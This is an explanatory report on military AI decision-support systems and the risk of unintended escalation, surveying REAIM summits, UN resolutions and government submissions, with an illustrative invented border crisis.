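# Military AI and the risk of unintended escalation between states: what international dialogues say and what the evidence shows

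## What AI decision support does, and how wars can grow without anyone intending it

An AI decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions to help a human who formally makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence, propose targets and compare courses of action. Governments discuss them with companies, researchers and civil society groups at the United Nations and at the REAIM summits, conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that began in The Hague in 2023. These meetings are called multistakeholder dialogues, and they usually have no power to bind anyone. Participants repeatedly warn that AI leaves leaders less time to think, and so makes a dispute between two states more likely to grow into a war that neither wanted. Whether they are right depends partly on what the software does inside a headquarters and partly on how conflicts grow.

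### From sensor to decision

Computers helped commanders make decisions long before the current wave of AI. The newer systems use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following a programmer's rules, and increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides what these systems do into describing, predicting and recommending. A system may flag a suspicious vehicle, forecast where enemy troops will move, or nominate a target, and some do all three.

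*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on gaps in US rules, illustrates the sequence with a case that starts with a satellite image of concealed vehicles. The image reaches the headquarters as raw sensor data, along with intercepted radio calls and other material, more than analysts could look through by hand. Image-recognition software can pick out the shapes that resemble vehicles. People decided where to point the satellite, and other people, perhaps years earlier, chose the pictures used to train the software to recognize military vehicles.

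The software then combines the sources in a single display, called the fused picture. It links the vehicles to a conversation between enemy commanders and to social media posts by residents mentioning unusual military movement. If analysts have time, they can open each source and check whether the link holds.

The staff then needs an assessment of what is at the site and how much it matters. In the memo's example, the software places the site on a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of how much an attack would harm nearby civilians. An analyst decides which target to pursue and asks for courses of action, and the software pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area, and the revised proposal involves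 a munition with a larger blast radius. Finally, the commander, with a military lawyer, weighs the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians, and approves or refuses the strike.

AI can be used at every stage before the final choice, which a person still makes. By then, the commander is looking at a single site with its rank, a confidence level and a few options. A site that the software missed or ranked low may never come up. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* says that when several such systems feed into a single decision, an error in one can spread through the whole planning process.

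The software also deserves more trust at some stages than at others. Recognising a vehicle in a photograph is a well-defined task, but performance still depends on conditions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. Forecasting an enemy's next move is much harder. The paper compares it to tossing a coin, where many throws show that heads comes up half the time but don't help predict the next throw. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that data about war is scarce, and the ICRC adds that it can become outdated once fighting starts, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. In a crisis between states, the most important judgement is what the other government intends, and the software has the least evidence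 for that judgement.

The memo's example concerns a target in a war that has already begun, not the decision to go to war. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) knew of no AI decision-support system that governments use for that decision, except indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. For now, AI output most plausibly reaches a head of government in reports from intelligence staff.

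### Why armed forces want to decide first

Officers often describe their work as a cycle of four steps: observe (gather information), orient (make sense of it), decide and act. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed the idea from his study of air combat. Sensor data, the fused picture and the assessment belong to the first two steps, where AI seems likely to save the most time.

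Suppose an artillery unit takes thirty minutes to fire on a column after first sighting it, but the column moves on after twenty. The shells land on an empty field. If the unit can fire within ten minutes, it hits the column, and the enemy commander has to work out what happened and start again from a worse position. A side that is consistently faster forces its opponent to respond to situations that have already changed.

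Probasco and colleagues collected official statements that show how widely armed forces accept this reasoning. Japan set a target of speeding up decisions with AI by 2027. An Australian study warned that adversaries who embrace the technology will probably have a far shorter decision cycle, which is an argument for keeping pace with them whatever one thinks of the tools.

If a staff finishes in five minutes what used to take fifty, the commander can spend the other forty-five checking the result or act forty-five minutes sooner. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the software could allow more checking, because it frees people from sifting through intelligence by hand, but they warn that speed also lets attacks follow one another before better information arrives. The concern in the dialogues is decision-time compression, which means people have less time to check information and deliberate before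 they must act. The decision cycle comes from combat, where the opponent is already an enemy and delay can cost lives. In a crisis short of war, the same delay may give a government time to discover that a report was false.

### Why rules for weapons often miss these tools

Public debate about military AI has centred on autonomous weapons, which are usually defined by who picks the target. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, the directive distinguishes these from weapons that an operator supervises and can halt, and from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The June 2026 draft by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, quoted in the Lieber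 Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), similarly describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its human operator.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier may attack at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. In practice, the distinction can depend on how a system is used. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun add that an operator who passively approves whatever the software proposes has in effect turned a decision aid into an autonomous weapon.

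The rules rely on the definition, so they don't cover much of the software that shapes decisions. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it applies to weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it leaves out tools that analyse intelligence, suggest targets or rank courses of action. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear how far that duty extends to advisory software, while the ICRC holds that it covers any such software that influences how forces use their weapons. The UN talks may not close the gap either, because even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that ranks targets. In November 2026, according to Reuters' *Nations agree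 to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, states agreed to spend two more years developing rules and left open whether these would be binding.

The people who use the software must still follow international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Among other things, it requires attacks to distinguish soldiers from civilians and prohibits those expected to cause excessive civilian harm. These rules don't cover how the other government will interpret an attack, so a lawful strike can still widen a war.

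### Three routes to escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, emphasizes that significance depends on the participants' perceptions, so one side may cross the other's threshold without knowing it. Escalation can be vertical, meaning more intense violence, or horizontal, meaning a spread to new places or kinds of warfare, such as attacks on satellites.

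Governments sometimes escalate deliberately to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare. It expected a decisive advantage and no effective counter-move, but the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had anticipated.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something that it does not expect the other side to see as a major step. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against Bosnian Serb forces, US ships fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target. The planners chose the missiles for practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles in that conflict before, saw the attack as a major escalation.

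Accidental escalation results from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act, such as a crew bombing the wrong building or a patrol straying over a border. Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. Threats and defences may deter a government that means to escalate, but they do little to prevent accidents. For accidents, the study recommends training, discipline and clear rules on when to fire. For inadvertent escalation, it recommends that each side learn the other's thresholds and make its own clear.

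### An invented border incident

Imagine two rival neighbours, Arvia and Belmark. Belmark sends army engineers to repair a road destroyed by floods on its side of the border. Arvia's decision-support system combines drone video with radio traffic and classifies the convoy as an assault force. Arvia's staff now have a misperception, a wrong belief about what the other side is doing, can do or intends. The duty officer reads a border post's report of trucks full of gravel, but sees the software's 90 per cent confidence score and passes on the warning of an assault. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The ICRC considers it particularly strong under stress.

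An Arvian general moves artillery onto a ridge near the border. He considers it a routine precaution and expects the convoy to turn back. Belmark's government has always regarded guns on that ridge as the prelude to an invasion, so it mobilises two brigades. The escalation is inadvertent because the general meant to move the guns but did not mean to take a major step. He has also made a miscalculation, which is a wrong estimate of an action's consequences, including the other side's response. This differs from misperception, which is a mistake about the current facts, because he could have misjudged the effect of the guns even if he had known everything about the convoy.

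That night a Belmark gun crew enters the wrong coordinates during a drill and shells an Arvian village, which is accidental escalation. Arvia's cabinet believes Belmark's capital ordered the attack, so it bombs an airfield to force a halt, knowing that it is escalating the conflict. This escalation is deliberate, but it rests on a second misperception. The software made only one error, at the start, and people made every decision after that, so a rule that keeps a human in charge of each weapon would not have changed the outcome.

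Escalation depends partly on crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even when both expect war. If both air forces park their aircraft in the open within range of enemy missiles, whichever side fires first destroys the other's aircraft, so each government has a reason to strike first even if it would prefer peace. Hardened shelters weaken that reason. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes a similar danger in new nuclear states, whose leaders may feel that they must use their few weapons early because the weapons might not survive an attack.

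Real governments often stop well before this point. *Wars are not accidents* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders frequently hold back when the stakes are high. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American policymakers did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane. In January 2024, a drone attack by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers without starting a war between the United States and Iran. This is a serious objection to any account in which one mistake leads automatically to the next. But such restraint requires time to consult, verify what happened and get a message to the other side, and participants in the dialogues fear that AI will take that time away.

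### What could count as evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on that fear. Theorists reason from states' incentives and past crises, and historians reconstruct false alarms that came close to disaster. Experimenters measure how far people defer to a machine's advice, or run wargames, in which players take the roles of states or commanders and decide how to act in an invented crisis. Some experimenters give those roles to language models. Journalists and researchers record what they can of systems in use. All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would compare many similar crises, some with AI in the headquarters and some without, but wars between major powers are too rare for that. It would also need records of what the software displayed, which sources the officers checked, how long they took and how the other side understood the result. Governments keep such records secret, and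 the opponent's records are in a different archive. Assaad and Williams, writing about decisions to go to war, had to build their analysis around a hypothetical system.

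## The forums where states, companies and researchers discuss military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the two main series of talks on military AI. One is the REAIM summits, where governments decide whether to endorse a closing text. The other runs through the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The summit texts are voluntary and the Assembly's resolutions on this subject are recommendations, but both create a public record of which governments are willing to endorse a shared concern. That record has changed considerably since 2023.

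### Three summits

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The A Coruña text describes REAIM as a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative". Engineers and law professors can speak at a summit and influence the ideas discussed, while governments endorse the result.

The REAIM texts have become more specific. According to the Spanish hosts' summary, the Call to Action from The Hague urged governments and others to make responsible use of military AI a priority, and the Blueprint for Action from Seoul set out principles on international law, human control and accountability. The A Coruña text, Pathways to Action, was meant to turn principles into practice. It covers matters such as testing systems, training their operators and deciding who is accountable for the outcome.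 It also invites companies and universities to adopt the same practices "as applicable".

Support fell as the texts became more specific. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, counts more than 50 endorsing countries in 2023 and more than 60 in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña, 85 states attended and 35 had endorsed the text when the summit closed, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. RSIS counted 40 endorsements by 26 February, and a report on the summit by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank that works with the summits, gives "more than 40" (HCSS, 2026).

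Some delegates told Reuters that they were reluctant to sign joint agreements because they did not know where relations between the United States and Europe were heading. RSIS mentions fears in the weeks before the summit that the United States might annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, attributed the hesitation to the text, saying that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The summit also took place months late. Spain had planned it for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost some momentum during the delay.

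The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is better off without restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A government that slows its military AI to test it properly may fall behind a rival that does not. This problem would remain even if relations between allies improved. Brekelmans concluded from the pace of Russian and Chinese work that his country must develop AI quickly and keep working on responsible use. A voluntary text does little to resolve the dilemma, because a government that signs cannot check whether its rivals are also holding back.

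Some observers blame the lower count on the UN, which took up the subject in 2024 and gave governments another place to discuss it. RSIS rejects this explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea, which began REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions and intended the UN work to complement the summits. But the sponsors' intentions don't rule out that some governments, having voted for a UN resolution, saw less need to sign a summit text.

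The A Coruña text calls on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to strengthen links with industry, but the summit ended without any indication of who would host next. RSIS suggests that any fourth summit should focus less on another declaration and more on carrying out the existing ones.

### The Global Commission

At the 2023 summit, the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, a group of experts from different disciplines and regions. HCSS serves as its secretariat at the request of the Dutch foreign ministry. The Commission can advise governments but has no authority over them. According to HCSS, it published its report, *Responsible by Design*, on 24 September 2025 after 18 months of work, and five commissioners presented it in A Coruña.

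The summit text only takes note of the Commission's report, though HCSS regards the mention as proof that the Commission contributed directly to policy. RSIS compared the two documents and finds that governments adopted two of the Commission's five core recommendations. They accepted that military AI should follow international law and ethical principles, and that national policies should keep humans responsible for it, which were principles they had largely endorsed already. They left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts, all of which would have created new obligations or institutions. RSIS attributes the last two omissions to the cost of running new international bodies.

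### From the summits to the General Assembly

In 2024 the Dutch delegation told the General Assembly that it was time to bring the discussion of military AI to the UN, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C*. Disarmament proposals go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which includes all member states, and then to the full Assembly for a final vote. More than 60 delegations co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean draft. The South Korean delegate said the aim was to bring many countries into the conversation.

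The committee approved the resolution in November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. HCSS reports that the full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

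Member states asked for very little in the UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). They affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to disposal, encouraged one another to hold further discussions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. That focus matters for decision-support systems because the older UN talks on autonomous weapons mostly leave them aside.

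The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to invite contributions from companies, scientists, civil society groups and the ICRC, and to print them in an annex to the report. Governments' views went into the annex too, but they were also to be summarised in the report itself, which busy delegations are most likely to read.

The Secretary-General published the report in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in a yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes it as the first report on military AI by any Secretary-General. The same year, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which supports these talks, ran the Military AI, Peace and Security (MAPS) Dialogues, made up of two webinars and a closed meeting. The 2024 resolution had encouraged UN staff to organise such exchanges, provided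 that governments funded them through voluntary contributions.

A second resolution, adopted in December 2025, set up a separate three-day meeting for the talks in Geneva in 2026. The full Assembly voted 167 to 5 in favour, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The resolution gained eight votes over the previous year, but 11 more states took part in the vote, so the share in favour fell from about 96 to 94 per cent. Support remained overwhelming, and the important change was that the United States had switched to voting against.

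### Three days in Geneva

Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the meeting of 15 to 17 June 2026 the first of its kind under UN auspices. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) convened it with the Netherlands and South Korea, and India was a co-sponsor, according to NDTV. The rules were unusually open. The resolution allowed the "full participation" of states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, academia, civil society and industry, according to UNODA's page for the meeting. Participants could not adopt anything, and UNODA was to write a factual, non-binding summary of the discussion for the First Committee's session that autumn.

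UNODA's programme, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists a wide range of speakers, including a director at Microsoft, managers from the Turkish defence company HAVELSAN and the Indian drone maker ideaForge, an ICRC legal adviser and an official from Kenya's defence ministry. It also lists Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. Civil society groups attended too, including Privacy International, which presented recommendations (*Time to address the human rights implications of AI*, 2026).

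The organisers spent an early session asking participants what counts as the "military domain" and whether engineers and diplomats mean the same thing by basic terms. Shared definitions matter because delegations cannot exchange useful information about decision-support systems if one is thinking of a chatbot that summarises reports and another of software that ranks targets. Later sessions covered the design, testing, use and retirement of an AI system.

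Participants heard about systems already in service, including the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026. The United States did not attend, so no American official was there to explain how officers check the system's output or to correct any mistakes about it. Two people from American institutions were on the programme, one from Microsoft and one from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, but neither could speak for the US government.

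Klare reports that participants largely agreed more talks would be useful, but did not agree on what to do about the risks. Ambassador Song Si-Jin of South Korea suggested that governments use the following months to consider what the General Assembly might do next. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggest in *AI in the Military Domain* that the June meeting could be a model for a permanent forum to bring the scattered discussions together. They doubt this will be easy, because many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules jointly.

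UNIDIR held its own conference in Geneva on the following two days. Digital Watch's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) lists diplomats, military representatives, researchers and industry experts among those invited. UNIDIR also runs the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, a standing discussion group with technology companies that it set up with Microsoft in 2024. Participants in these meetings can discuss how companies build and test their products without any government having to defend a position. The meetings have no authority over what armed forces buy or how they use the software.

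Two UN votes in autumn 2026 dealt with related subjects but settled nothing about software that advises commanders. On 29 October, 163 states approved a resolution urging negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, as Excélsior reported in *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* (2026). Five voted against, including the United States and Russia, and nine abstained, including China. In November the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian resolution on AI whose sponsors had explicitly excluded military uses.

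### Why the United States, China and Russia hold back

The two largest military powers, the United States and China, have taken different positions. RSIS records that both endorsed the 2023 text, but Dawn reported that both earlier summits went ahead without China's endorsement.

| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
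| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| First UN resolution, December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | For | For |
| Second UN resolution, December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against | For |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 states at the close, at least 40 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The American position changed between the two UN votes, after Donald Trump had returned to office. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) quotes the US delegation's explanation that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution provided for a three-day meeting and a written summary, not a governance regime, so the objection was to where the talks might lead. That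 concern had some basis, since the ideas participants discussed in June included a binding ban on AI in targeting systems. But the United States gave up the chance to argue against a ban at the meeting.

Klare connects the vote with Trump's aim of winning what he calls a race for dominance in AI. The US position also changed on issues other than AI. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a civil society newsletter that follows the committee, found that the new American position showed in the committee's voting results that year. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US representative in the Security Council again rejected global governance of AI. That debate was about AI and international security in general, but the US made the same argument it had used against the military resolution.

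China's behaviour is harder to explain. In the same Security Council debate, its representative, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation, and accused some major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. That complaint gives China a reason to prefer the UN, where every state has a vote, to summits that American allies have hosted. But China endorsed the text from The Hague, so the choice of host cannot be the whole explanation. It stopped endorsing summit texts when they became more detailed, and the UN resolutions it supported ask for little beyond reports and meetings. Most likely, China supports discussion but avoids commitments about how its own forces should work. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations sees a similar pattern in the talks on autonomous weapons. She told Excélsior that China maintains a calculated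 ambiguity by favouring a binding treaty only once conditions are ripe.

Russia voted against both UN resolutions on military AI but took part in the June meeting, where its representative was, in Klare's words, "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". Neither resolution was binding, so this objection, like the American one, concerns measures that might follow. Russia is willing to use the UN for AI issues that suit it, and drafted its own resolution with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. That resolution opposes the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies and calls for developing nations to have wider access. The sponsors left out military uses, so Russia avoided discussing its own armed forces. The Second Committee approved the resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026),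 a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### What wide participation gains and costs

Open forums include people who know things that diplomats do not. A company that builds a decision-support system knows which conditions it tested the system under and which it left out. The ICRC knows how armed forces behave in war, and officials from countries that buy their military software abroad can describe what sellers fail to tell them. Because governments keep most information about these systems secret, outside researchers are sometimes the only participants who can speak freely about them.

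Including companies also brings in commercial interests. HAVELSAN and ideaForge sell to armed forces, and the June programme invited companies to demonstrate products they had developed to strengthen peace and security. Delegates at such a demonstration see products working, although the dialogues focus mainly on the consequences of failure. States have been careful to keep control of the talks. One question on the programme was how future talks could include other participants "while preserving State-led decision making".

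The REAIM text from A Coruña omitted most of the Commission's core recommendations, even though the United States and China stayed out, which might have left the others free to agree on something stronger. Many smaller states stayed out too. A government that dislikes a REAIM text can decline to sign it but can't veto it, as it could in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that any one country can block an agreement there, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result in November 2026.

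The missing signatures matter more for escalation than for some other problems. If 40 governments agree to test their targeting software properly, civilians in their wars may be safer even if no one else signs. But a war that neither side wants begins between two particular states, and measures such as exchanging information or setting up a crisis line work only if both take part. A promise between Spain and South Korea would not help American and Chinese commanders understand each other's ships in the Taiwan Strait. Middle powers can keep the subject on the agenda and work out procedures that others might adopt later, and RSIS is right that REAIM does not need a superpower to survive. To reduce the danger between rivals directly, though, it would need them to take part.

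Unofficial talks reach some of the people whom the larger forums miss. Since 2019, experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have met to discuss AI and security. Xiao Qian, who spoke in Geneva, is the Tsinghua centre's deputy director. Participants can test ideas without committing their governments to them and can report back on how the other side thinks, but the two governments decide whether to act on those reports.

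## What the dialogues say the danger is

Governments and experts in these forums have described their fears in a UN report, a summary of the MAPS Dialogues, the Global Commission's report and the three summit texts. These documents record what people who know armed forces or software well expect to go wrong, but they don't show that it has.

The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) is the Secretary-General's report that followed the 2024 resolution. His staff condensed replies from 31 governments and the European Union into a few pages, mostly without naming the government behind each point, so "several States" could mean three or fifteen. UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* covers the webinars, which had nine speakers in total and about 200 attendees each, and the closed meeting of 33 delegates. Under that meeting's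 rules, UNODA could report the arguments but not who made them. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) was written by the Global Commission, whose 18 members include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. The commissioners had room to argue a case and cite sources.

All three documents warn of rushed decisions, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate groups had reached it independently. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolution, and ministries from both countries commented on the Commission's draft. South Korea also paid for the MAPS Dialogues, and the Commission sent its own submission to the Secretary-General.

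The REAIM summit texts deal mainly with what governments should do. The other documents explain more fully why AI might lead two states into war.

### From faster decisions to a wider war

Governments' central warning in the United Nations report is that AI could make misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation more likely, either because military operations become faster and larger or because the technology fails. They said the same causes could also lower the threshold for using force.

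UNODA gives the clearest account of how speed could lead to unintended escalation. Software helps military staff interpret complicated information sooner, so commanders decide sooner, with less time to deliberate and less chance to work out why the software reached its conclusion. Participants thought this made error, miscalculation and escalation more likely, especially under stress and in a crisis.

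The Dutch government added that the software's analysis may not match what armed forces intend. Suppose a navy sails out for an exercise and the other side's software classifies this as preparation for an attack. If that side's officers have sped up their decision-making, they have less time to discover the mistake. But the Dutch government also named speed and scale as the main military benefits of AI, and the United Nations report lists speed as a chief advantage. None of the three documents estimates, in its discussion of escalation, how much time a headquarters would gain or lose.

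A shorter deadline would do less harm if officers questioned the software's output. But governments told the Secretary-General they feared people would trust such software too much, and the report attributes this automation bias to insufficient training. Participants in the MAPS Dialogues said people also defer too readily when a display makes the output look more certain than the data justify. They worried, too, that an operator might reject a correct output because it contradicts what he already believes. If Arvia's software had correctly identified Belmark's convoy as engineers, a general who expected an invasion might still have sent his guns to the ridge.

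GC REAIM also warns of anchoring, in which an early estimate influences later judgements even after new data contradict it. The commissioners fear, too, that officers who rely on software for years will lose the ability to reason without it. They discuss both problems in relation to wartime targeting, but a cabinet could anchor on a first estimate of an enemy's intentions in the same way.

Technical failures can produce wrong outputs that officers then trust. UNODA reports that probabilistic systems may behave unpredictably when data are sparse, noisy or unlike the conditions in which they operate, and that an adversary can corrupt the data. Norway was particularly concerned about cyber defence, where a highly automated system with no human supervision might respond to something that was not an attack, which could lead to rapid accidental escalation.

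Governments also complained that complex AI systems are "black boxes". An officer may not know why his own system raised an alarm. A government may also not know what its rival's systems can do, and GC REAIM argues that uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities and intentions can create fear and pressure to escalate. Software that explained its output better would help the officer, but it would not reduce a government's uncertainty about its rival.

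The claim that military AI lowers the threshold for using force fits badly with the other claims. Greece linked the lower threshold to faster decisions and to uncrewed systems replacing people on the battlefield. A government that risks drones instead of soldiers may be more willing to attack, but that would be deliberate escalation. Better information about the enemy's intentions would not prevent it. The United Nations report instead attributes the lower threshold to speed, scale and technical failure. It is unclear why technical failure would make a government more willing to fight. Elsewhere in the report, governments describe the reduced danger to their soldiers as a contribution to peace and security.

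Competition could make several of these problems worse. Participants in the MAPS Dialogues thought that armed forces hoping to gain an advantage would field systems before testing them properly, so an arms race would lead to more technical failures. The Dutch argued that new applications appear too quickly for defenders to find counters, which could favour the attacker and damage crisis stability. GC REAIM describes a nuclear version of this problem, in which a government fears that a rapid, AI-assisted attack would destroy its weapons before it could use them.

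The table compares the three documents. For GC REAIM, it covers the part on peace and security unless the entry mentions another part.

| Claim | United Nations | UNODA | GC REAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time to decide | Yes | Yes, with the fullest explanation | Yes |
| Excessive trust | Yes | Yes, and too little trust | In its part on armed conflict |
| Technical failure | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly in a footnote |
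| Opaque systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a footnote |
| Lower threshold for force | Yes | No | No |
| Arms race | Yes | Yes, as pressure to field systems early | Mainly as a race for AI that could match people at most tasks |
| Danger in nuclear command | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What each contributor stresses

China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel all replied to the Secretary-General, but the annex contains no American reply. The UN printed the replies it had received by 11 April 2025 and said it would post later ones online, so the absence of an American reply is not evidence of what American officials thought about escalation. Allies' replies included some American ideas. Israel based much of its reply on the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles drawn up under US leadership, and several other governments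 praised the declaration.

The Dutch reply explains escalation in unusual detail. China's reply gives it one sentence, which calls for efforts to avoid misunderstandings and miscalculations and to prevent an arms race. It also urges countries, "especially the major Powers", not to seek absolute military superiority through AI. China therefore treats governments' ambitions as the source of the danger. Its reply doesn't discuss shorter decision times or officers who trust software too much, both of which could lead to escalation even between governments with modest aims.

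India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed neighbours, describe the problem very differently. India acknowledged ethical, legal and security challenges but did not mention escalation. It asked others not to stigmatise the technology and said AI might help armed forces obey the laws of war. Pakistan began with nuclear weapons, arguing that deterrence depends on human rationality, perception and political decisions, and that AI could reduce the role of all three. It also warned that decision-support systems in conventional forces could cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons, a rare case of a government applying the general warning to circumstances like its own.

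Israel named no specific danger of escalation. It said that the military use of AI should enhance international security, and it welcomed discussion of "potential risks" without describing any. Self-interest may partly explain this, since Israeli forces already use AI to find targets, but the Netherlands and Norway also want military AI and both gave detailed warnings.

Governments disagree about which systems deserve the most attention. Egypt listed inadvertent escalation among the risks, but wanted talks to concentrate on command and control and on target selection. It considered AI for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance less disruptive. Norway wanted to focus on systems that support combat operations, including those that show commanders what is happening around them. GC REAIM also ranks intelligence among its highest priorities, because intelligence data feed into command systems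 and errors can accumulate on the way. For escalation between states, Norway and GC REAIM have the stronger case, because a false intelligence assessment can start a crisis before anyone has selected a target.

The Secretary-General's summary of risks draws only on what governments wrote. The annex contains 18 submissions from other contributors, 12 of them listed under civil society. Three of those 12 come from branches of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, although the resolution had asked for a focus on uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Another comes from the Global Commission, which the UN classifies as civil society even though a foreign ministry created it.

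The ICRC's warnings about errors that spread and about automation bias would also apply to a crisis between governments. But the ICRC works to limit suffering in war, so it has less reason to focus on how wars between states begin.

Of the academic contributors, a research project at the Australian National University comes closest to that question, because it studies AI in decisions to resort to force. UNIDIR is also listed under the scientific community. A third submission came from researchers at three universities and the T.M.C. Asser Institute in The Hague. GC REAIM adopted their definition of a decision-support system, which covers collecting and analysing data as well as recommending action. That definition includes the intelligence tools that Egypt would treat as a lower priority.

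Microsoft was the only company listed in the annex. HAVELSAN and ideaForge, which both sent speakers to the Geneva meeting a year later, are not on the list. One large American software company can't represent the firms that build military systems, so the record is little evidence of whether those firms share the diplomats' fears.

### The claim that AI could calm a crisis

Several governments told the Secretary-General that AI could make conflict less likely. The United Nations report summarises their argument that better awareness of the situation could reduce risks and help to de-escalate conflicts. Austria said that software that sorts and classifies sensor data could give leaders more and better information when tensions between states are high. The Netherlands mentioned early warning and crisis management. Both governments also warned of unintended escalation, so the same reply can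 contain both views, and the disagreement is about how people will use the technology.

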